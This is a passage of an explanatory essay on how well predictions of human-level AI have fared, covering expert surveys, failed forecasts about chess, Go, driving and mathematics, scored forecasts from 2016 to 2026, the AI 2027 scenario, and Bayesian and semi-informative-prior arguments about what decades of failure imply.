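People can also misreport a survey question when presenting the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* after criticism. The expected share and the probability can be very different, because a person could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to describe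 it as rapid.

### Did belief fall after the early failures?

No known survey predates the early failures, so the surveys can't show that those failures made researchers lose faith in human-level AI. Michie's survey may have come after confidence had already fallen, or it may reflect what most computer scientists had always thought.

Differences in wording and in who was surveyed probably explain most of the apparent fall in belief between 1972 and 2006. In Michie's 1972 survey, 42% expected to wait more than 50 years, while at AI@50 in 2006, 81% said either that or "never". But the AI@50 question covered every aspect of human intelligence, which is a harder target, and included "never" as an option, while the longest wait in Michie's published results is "more than 50 years". By 2011 the typical wait in surveys was down to about 40 years, although nothing had happened in AI since 2006 that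 would explain such a change.

Only the AI Impacts surveys are similar enough to each other to reveal a trend. They show belief in human-level AI rising, but they began in 2016, when machine learning was already succeeding.

No known survey between 1972 and 2005 asked researchers when they expected human-level AI. That gap covers the Lighthill report, the boom in expert systems and the collapse that followed. The answers from 1972 and 2006 fit several accounts of those years. Researchers may have become steadily more doubtful, or they may have regained hope in the early 1980s and lost it again after 1987. Their private opinions may also have hardly changed while they learned not to mention them. Surveys also reach only people still in the field, so the one at Dartmouth in 2006 would have missed someone who gave up on human-level AI in 1975 and left to work on databases.

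## Predictions that AI would not succeed, and forecasts scored since 2016

Simon and Minsky are famous for expecting too much of AI, but sceptics also predicted that machines would not do things they later did. Since 2016, forecasters have made enough predictions with specific dates for others to score them. In the past few years, most of the large errors have been underestimates of AI progress.

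### Chess, Go and left turns

Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, and he liked to tell how a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers ran a headline to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had only described the programs of 1965, which is a fair reading of what he wrote. But he had also argued that good chess depends on noticing things outside one's attention, and Mac Hack played like an ordinary club player without doing this.

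In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though it could only play chess. Hofstadter had made the same assumption as the optimists of the 1950s, that great chess takes the core of human intelligence. The optimists saw chess programs improving and concluded that general intelligence was close, while Hofstadter thought general intelligence was far off and so expected an unbeatable chess program to be far off too.

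Go has many more possible moves than chess, so it became the next example of a game computers couldn't master. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years or longer to beat people at it. By 2014 the best programs could beat a professional who gave them a four-stone head start. Rémi Coulom, a leading expert who had written one of these programs, told *Wired* that winning without the head start was maybe ten years away. AlphaGo did this 17 months later, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Coulom's guess was sensible if programs kept improving at the same rate, but he didn't foresee how well neural networks would learn to judge a position.

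In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that because computers follow rules, people would keep the work whose rules nobody can state. One example was turning left across oncoming traffic, a decision affected by so many things that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it. That same year, the best vehicle in a Pentagon race for driverless cars got about seven miles along a desert course of more than 140. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly by themselves, with a person ready to take over.

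Levy and Murnane predicted that machines would not do tasks, such as driving, for which nobody had stated the rules. Their prediction about driving failed within a few years. They correctly expected that nobody would write down everything a driver knows, but driverless cars did not need this because they learned much of it from data.

### Cars, radiologists and code

Optimists about driverless cars did no better. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true on time, and when Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was selling hundreds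 of thousands of rides a week in several cities.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known prediction about a profession: "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it completely obvious that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, marks this prediction as missed, mainly because the number of American radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

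Those numbers show that Hinton gave bad advice, because a student who followed it would have stayed out of a profession with a staff shortage. The numbers are much weaker evidence against his claim that machines would outperform radiologists, because hospitals could still need radiologists for the rest of the job even if a program read every scan more accurately. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

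In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. When the first deadline passed in September, people still wrote most of the world's new code, and AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss too. In October Amodei said the 90 percent figure was already right for much of Anthropic. He had never specified whose code he meant, so his forecast was either about a month late or much further off.

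By September 2026 the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts and found that only one had come true. But it picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. The one that came true was from a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had committed himself only to a chance of at least 16% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

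Pass-or-fail grading also counts a forecast that is a year late the same as one that is thirty years late, though the difference matters for planning. A company that prepared for Amodei's deadline was ready slightly too soon, whereas one that prepared for Simon's chess champion would have waited three decades. But a forecast with a short deadline can still be far off in proportion. Something that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as expected, compared with about four times for Simon's chess champion.

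### Brooks's New Year scorecards

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many of them say that something will not happen before a given date, so they can be wrong only if progress is faster than he expected.

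Brooks was reacting against the hype of the time, and he did much better than Musk. He thought robots with dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030, and no robot would seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. His weakest prediction was that no driverless taxi service in a big American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area, before the early 2030s. Waymo's service in San Francisco seems to have done this by 2024. Brooks objects that the cars are not truly driverless, because remote staff help them when they get stuck.

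Brooks also expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. A few such stories appeared, but language models then made deep learning more important than ever. In his latest scorecard, from January 2026, he added new predictions for the next ten years. One is that robot hands on sale in 2036 will still be far clumsier than human hands.

### How the 2016 survey did

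AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 milestones and human-level AI. For each milestone, they gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, worked out which milestones AI had reached and compared the dates with the median answers. He counted six that the experts had put too early and six too late. (The dates in his table suggest eight too early, but three of those are off by a year or less.) The experts had said 2023 for a school history essay, which was exactly right. Only one result fell outside their range of reasonable dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

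This is an impressive result, but Alexander could score only the milestones whose date had passed or that AI had already reached. The experts' two latest dates for mathematics were 2051, for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard university contest, and 2066, for proving theorems good enough for top journals. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human had scored 90. AI was proving theorems of the required quality by 2026. These forecasts were therefore about 26 and 40 years too late, much larger errors than any that Alexander could count in 2023. The experts were too optimistic about physical skills, however, and expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021.

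The forecasts from the same survey in 2022 were much less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the new median forecast. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. In a few cases, AI had reached the milestone before the survey began. For example, the poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the experts predicted that this would happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the experts had put between four and ten years away.

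Alexander suspects that the experts never really calculated dates. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless may say "about six years" whenever anyone asks. If the problem is then solved in 2023, that answer is nearly right in a 2016 survey but about five years too late in a 2022 one. If the experts had always given the same wait, the typical predicted date for a milestone would have moved six years later between the surveys. It moved three years, halfway between that and keeping the same date, so the good score in 2016 may have been partly luck.

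### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate, rather than guess, when human-level AI would arrive. Her forecast, known as "biological anchors", required an estimate of how much computing the brain does, but not an understanding of how it thinks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the calculation worked and why the date it produced now looks too late.

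Cotra measured computing in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ of them. She made several guesses about how many it would take to train a human-level AI. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one started from all the computing that animal brains had done over the course of evolution. She weighted these guesses and combined them. Then she estimated when a developer could afford that much computing, given that companies spend more each year, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms need fewer operations.

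Multiplying these three trends together gives the yearly growth in "effective" computing, which was about 3.6-fold on Cotra's assumptions. If human-level AI needs a trillion (10¹²) times as much effective computing as GPT-3, developers would reach it in 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years at that rate. But according to data from the research group Epoch AI, effective computing actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, which shortens the wait to 12 years. Cotra's own date was in the 2050s, later than this simple calculation gives, partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually.

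Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers could improve programs for a narrow, well-defined task faster than general ones. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements on easy ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put Epoch AI's data into a 2023 version of the model, the date came out as 2030.

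Cotra's date is still decades away, so her forecast has not failed. But she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, and in 2022 she moved her estimate to 2040. She was right about the most disputed part of her argument, that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, but one badly estimated number was enough to move the date by about twenty years.

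### Scores for 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people who earned the name by predicting world politics unusually well, in a large tournament in 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

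Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores AI had reached by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they expected 88% but the best model got 81%.

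Todd, a writer, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026 he scored his own and others' forecasts for the past 18 months. Many of them came from the institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers are more considered than most. The table gives some of the forecasts Todd scored. The time horizon is the length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

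| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on very hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

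Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only by a little. Todd suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. This seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger, which lists forecasts by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among its failures. But the site records only whether an event happened by its date, while Todd considers how late it was.

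Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a test like FrontierMath, he should have seen a rise from 2% to 4% as a doubling, and so as a sign that 10% could soon become 20%, not 12%.

He chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concern tests that are easy to mark and that AI companies compete on. Progress is probably faster on such tests than on work that nobody has turned into a test. But the revenue figures, which reflect what customers pay for rather than test scores, support the same conclusion.

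### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. An OpenAI system solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. It took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). In November AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also separated two important classes of algebraic problem within the same ten days, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could predict.

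Hardly anyone predicted this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a major solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

AI still doesn't do everything that mathematicians do. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of study. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, which makes their progress more surprising.

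The next table compares how long people expected to wait for some events with how long they did wait.

| Prediction | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computers do well at a five-minute imitation game | 50 years | About 75 years |
| Simon, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 39 years |
| Coulom, 2014: program beats a Go professional without a head start | 10 years | 17 months |
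| AI researchers, 2022: the five milestones that ChatGPT reached | 4 to 10 years | 3 months |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a major open maths problem | About 30 years | 21 months |

Simon's wait was about four times as long as he expected, and the wait in the mathematical case was about one-seventeenth as long as expected. These cases show that sceptics can also be wrong by decades, but they are striking examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show which kind of error is more common.

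### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might progress up to the end of 2027. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Many readers thought this absurdly fast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events so far with the AI 2027 scenario and expressed the result as a pace. If a step predicted to take six months takes nine, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or about 67%. Across what they could measure, they put the overall pace at roughly 65%, which they revised to about 75% in July. Another way of averaging had given 75% from the start, but they had preferred the figure less favorable to their scenario.

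The story's predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. If events move at 65% of the story's pace, those it places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. A forecast too fast by that amount is more accurate than nearly all the others from early 2025.

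Forecasters who grade themselves can be generous, and vague forecasts make this easier. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the yearly *State of AI Report*, judged that two of his ten predictions for the past year were right, five partly right and three wrong. He graded strictly, requiring a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that his last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027" with no definition, so nobody will know how to score it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and four as impossible to judge yet. The clear failure was his claim that AI models anyone can download would decline.

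### Where little has changed

Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd had agreed, and expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while. So the same people could be far too cautious about AI's capabilities and still predict its economic effects quite accurately.

In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu offer one explanation by comparing intelligence to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower helped, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also had to change. Patel offers another explanation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He says that current models can't learn on the job as people do, so it's naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work.

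If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, the economy will change slowly even after machines can do every job. But if the only obstacle is that models can't learn on the job, the effects could come quickly once researchers solve that problem. The forecasts that have held up so far are consistent with both explanations.

### Who changed their mind in 2026

Several well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates in November 2026, after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

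The *AI 2027* team had already been shortening its forecasts. Over the winter, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it to November 2027. His co-authors were much less sure. Lifland's middle estimate in August was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

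Then *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their original story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. These forecasters had expected very fast progress but spent much of the year explaining that events were behind schedule, and they now found that they had underestimated it.

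Patel changed his mind more abruptly. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. METR's findings were part of his evidence, but the results in mathematics persuaded him most. He argues that AI research, like proving theorems, involves many well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that solving them is worth even more to an AI company than to a mathematician.

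Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has barely changed his forecast for human-level AI. In 2011 he wrote that its mean was 2028, and that he expected an impressive early version by the end of 2019, which was a few years too soon. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he later gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

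Others have changed their views less. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the new dates are a step in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and says many of them should have updated months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of its panel had barely changed their view of AI's eventual importance between the first survey and spring 2026. They answered before the results in mathematics and METR's findings, so their next answers may be different.

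Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is the best-known forecaster with a much later date. His median for full automation is 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance that AI will rapidly improve itself within three years at 10–20%, because he doubts that better software can keep progress accelerating without much more computing power and data. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If the title of the 2025 interview fairly summarizes Erdil's view then, he has also moved his date earlier.

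Both men made testable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. The researchers of 2016 had expected such laundry-folding robots by 2021.

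## Does a record of failed predictions justify doubt?

The argument from failed predictions is that people confidently predicted human-level AI in the past and were wrong, and today's predictions are of the same kind, so they will probably fail too. By 2016, Muehlhauser had come across a version of this argument in which AI has been "prone to repeated over-hype", so people should expect current projections to be too optimistic.

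The founders' forecasts make the first premise hard to dispute, but it gives less reason for doubt than it seems to. Until a machine exists, every prediction that it would exist by now has failed, however close the machine is. On 8 December 1903 Samuel Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac River, as it had two months earlier. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew. A list of overdue predictions of powered flight made between those two dates would have contained only failures. The number of missed dates matters less than how long people have been trying and how surprising such a long wait would be if success were near.

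### Too early, unskilled or never

People draw three conclusions from the failed predictions: that the dates predicted today are too early, that the forecasters have no skill, or that human-level AI will never come. None of these follows from the failed predictions and our poor understanding of human thought alone.

To show that the dates now predicted for human-level AI are too early, a doubter has to show that forecasters err in one direction for a reason that still applies, such as a habit of overlooking obstacles. But predictions with a steady bias are still useful. If a supplier always promises a shop new shoes in two weeks and always takes three, the manager soon learns to add a week. A doubter who relies on such a bias is therefore admitting that forecasters know something about when human-level AI will arrive.

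To show that AI forecasters have no skill, a doubter would have to compare their predicted dates with a simple rule or with other people's guesses. A missed date isn't enough, because someone who predicted 20 years when the wait was 60 still did better than someone who predicted 500. If forecasters do lack skill, we should ignore their dates, but that wouldn't mean that human-level AI is far off.

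A doubter who concludes that human-level AI will never come needs a separate reason to think it impossible, because the same predictions would have failed if it were merely a long way off. The online edition of *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) quotes a simple model from a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In the model, a coin toss decides each year whether AI arrives, and nobody knows how biased the coin is. If the chance of AI were 10% each year, the chance of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%, so such a wait nearly rules out a chance that high. But the chance of the same wait is 76% if AI takes 200 years on average, and almost 100% if it takes two million. Fifty-six years without AI therefore barely help in choosing between an average wait of 200 years and one of two million, or between two million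 and never.

### Forty-six years without success

A made-up example shows how much a long run of failure should change a person's mind. Suppose someone in 1960 considers three possibilities: human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year ("fast"), a 1% chance each year ("slow"), or no chance of ever arriving ("never"). They assign a 40% probability to "fast", 40% to "slow" and 20% to "never".

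By 2006, the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 46 years have passed without success. The chance of this is 0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 9.4% under "fast", 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 63% under "slow" and 100% under "never". The person multiplies each starting weight by the corresponding chance, then divides each result by the sum of all three so that the new weights add up to 100%.

| | Fast | Slow | Never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
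| Weight in 1960 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of 46 years without success | 9.4% | 63% | 100% | |
| Weight × chance | 3.8% | 25.2% | 20% | 49% |
| Weight in 2006 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 100% |

The chance that human-level AI arrives in any 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% under "fast" and 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% under "slow". The overall chance was therefore 0.4 × 64% + 0.4 × 18% ≈ 33% in 1960, and it is about 14% with the 2006 weights. On these numbers, forty-six years of failure should have made a person much more doubtful, but a 14% chance is still too high to ignore.

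Now suppose the person sees rapid progress that is ten times more likely under "fast" than under "slow" or "never". Multiplying the weight on "fast" by ten and dividing by the new total gives about 46% for "fast", 30% for "slow" and 24% for "never". The chance of arrival in the next 20 years rises to 35%, slightly higher than in 1960. This one piece of evidence cancels the effect of 46 years of failure because that failure was only about seven times more likely under "slow" than under "fast", and about 11 times more likely under "never" than under "fast".

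Different starting weights give very different answers. Someone who gave "never" 80% in 1960 and split the rest equally would have put the 20-year chance at 8% then and 2% in 2006. The evidence of progress would have brought it back to just under 8%. The factor of ten is also hard to estimate. Simon thought the programs of 1957 were strong evidence that human-level AI was near, and his main mistake was overestimating the strength of that evidence.

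The calculation also assumes that a failed year doesn't reduce the number of possibilities left to try, but in some searches each failure does. Falk and colleagues asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. As the searcher opens empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises.

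| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In their first group of 61 students, nobody who was asked for numbers for the desk got them right, and many assumed that the chances stayed the same throughout. The forum post *Hope Function* applies the puzzle to checking each year whether AI has arrived, and concludes that it counters a common way of mocking old forecasts. If each failure rules out an approach, a researcher can reasonably become less confident that AI will ever arrive but more confident that it will arrive next year.

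That defence works only if researchers test each approach properly, and they didn't do that with neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving limits on what simple neural networks could do. Funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Decades later, larger networks running on much faster computers succeeded. Researchers had given up on a successful approach too soon, so their early failures were weaker evidence about the remaining approaches than a careful search would have provided.

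### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a fuller version of this calculation for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much research and computing has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then estimated the probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. Davidson defined AGI as a program or set of programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

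He began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events nobody knows anything about. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* years, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening the next year. AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the chance was 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that the people at Dartmouth should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, which is less cautious than even Simon was.

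Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-year chance that he estimated from other ambitious projects. In his preferred version, if the first-year chance is 1/*N*, the chance for the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). The table applies this formula to the 16 years after the field began and to the 16 years after 2020.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failed years |
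|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failure greatly lowers the estimates of people who expected quick success but barely changes anyone else's. Someone who initially gave AGI a 1/300 chance per year expected it to take about 300 years, so they would not be surprised by 64 years without it. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 could not be relying mainly on the record of failure. They must have thought, before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

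The weight on "never" behaves the same way. It doubled in the example with "fast" and "slow" because 40% of the starting weight was on a possibility that the long wait made very unlikely. If a person starts with 20% on "impossible" and otherwise uses a first-year chance of 1/300, the 64 years raise it only to 23%.

The result therefore depends mostly on the first-year chance, and Davidson admitted that his evidence for it was weak. He listed 11 very significant scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years. Data on famous mathematical conjectures suggested that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transform work throughout society are rarer, which suggested a figure below 1 in 130. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

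He also tried defining an attempt at AGI as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or in the computing used for the largest AI system, instead of as a calendar year. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. The central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research and to 15% when he counted computing. He then combined the three measures, assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with other reasonable choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

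A doubter might object that building AGI takes many steps, so a constant chance of success for each attempt is unrealistic. Davidson tested models with several steps and found that after about fifty years their results were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. But he made no assumption about how many steps remained. Someone who knew that several independent steps were left would estimate a much lower chance.

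Excluding the early failures raises the estimate only slightly, unless one also expected AGI to be fairly easy. An optimist might exclude them because, by the estimate Davidson used, computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000. If serious attempts began then, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 9%.

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, how they work, how much computing AGI might need and what AI researchers expect, so that he could find a sensible starting point before considering such evidence. In 2021 he thought including it would lower the near-term chance of AGI, because the best systems were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduced his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Since then, most evidence of the kinds he left out has suggested a higher chance, so neither figure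 is a sensible forecast today. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary, concluded only that AGI this century was at least plausible.

### Which predictions belong together

The second premise puts today's predictions in the same reference class as Simon's and Minsky's. Forecasting from a reference class is often called taking the outside view. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this method improves accuracy in some fields, but point out that people rarely justify grouping particular cases together.

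One suggested test of a historical pattern is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still hold. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses the series to estimate when an AI revolution will come. But industry might have started much later if Europe had lacked coal, which would have changed the estimate. Such a change would be less likely to break Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

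The list of failed AI predictions does badly on this test. If Simon, Minsky and Good had all gone into other fields, the list would be much shorter, even though human-level AI might be no closer. Decades would still have passed without human-level AI, so their passing is better evidence than the list.

Predictions also rest on different methods. Simon, Minsky and Good relied mostly on judgement, and their dates were decades too early. Cotra's 2020 forecast relied on trends in computing, and its date now looks too late, since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Alexander's essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). The forum post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The post does identify an estimate that no trend could supply,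 but its criticism of Cotra seems premature, because nobody will know how much computing AGI needs until someone builds it.

A forecast based on measured performance did much better. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Simon had predicted much the same event and missed by thirty years. The comparison is a little unfair to him because Russell and Norvig were looking only two years ahead. But they also had ratings that showed how fast programs were improving and how far the programs still had to go, whereas Simon had no such ratings.

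Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no comparable measure existed for human-level AI. The closest measure now is the length of tasks AI can complete. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that AI matched people on tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling every five months. Five years at that rate would bring 12 doublings, raising the length to about 24,600 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. The commenter more cautiously expected tasks of months to years, and judged that long enough for most of what people do.

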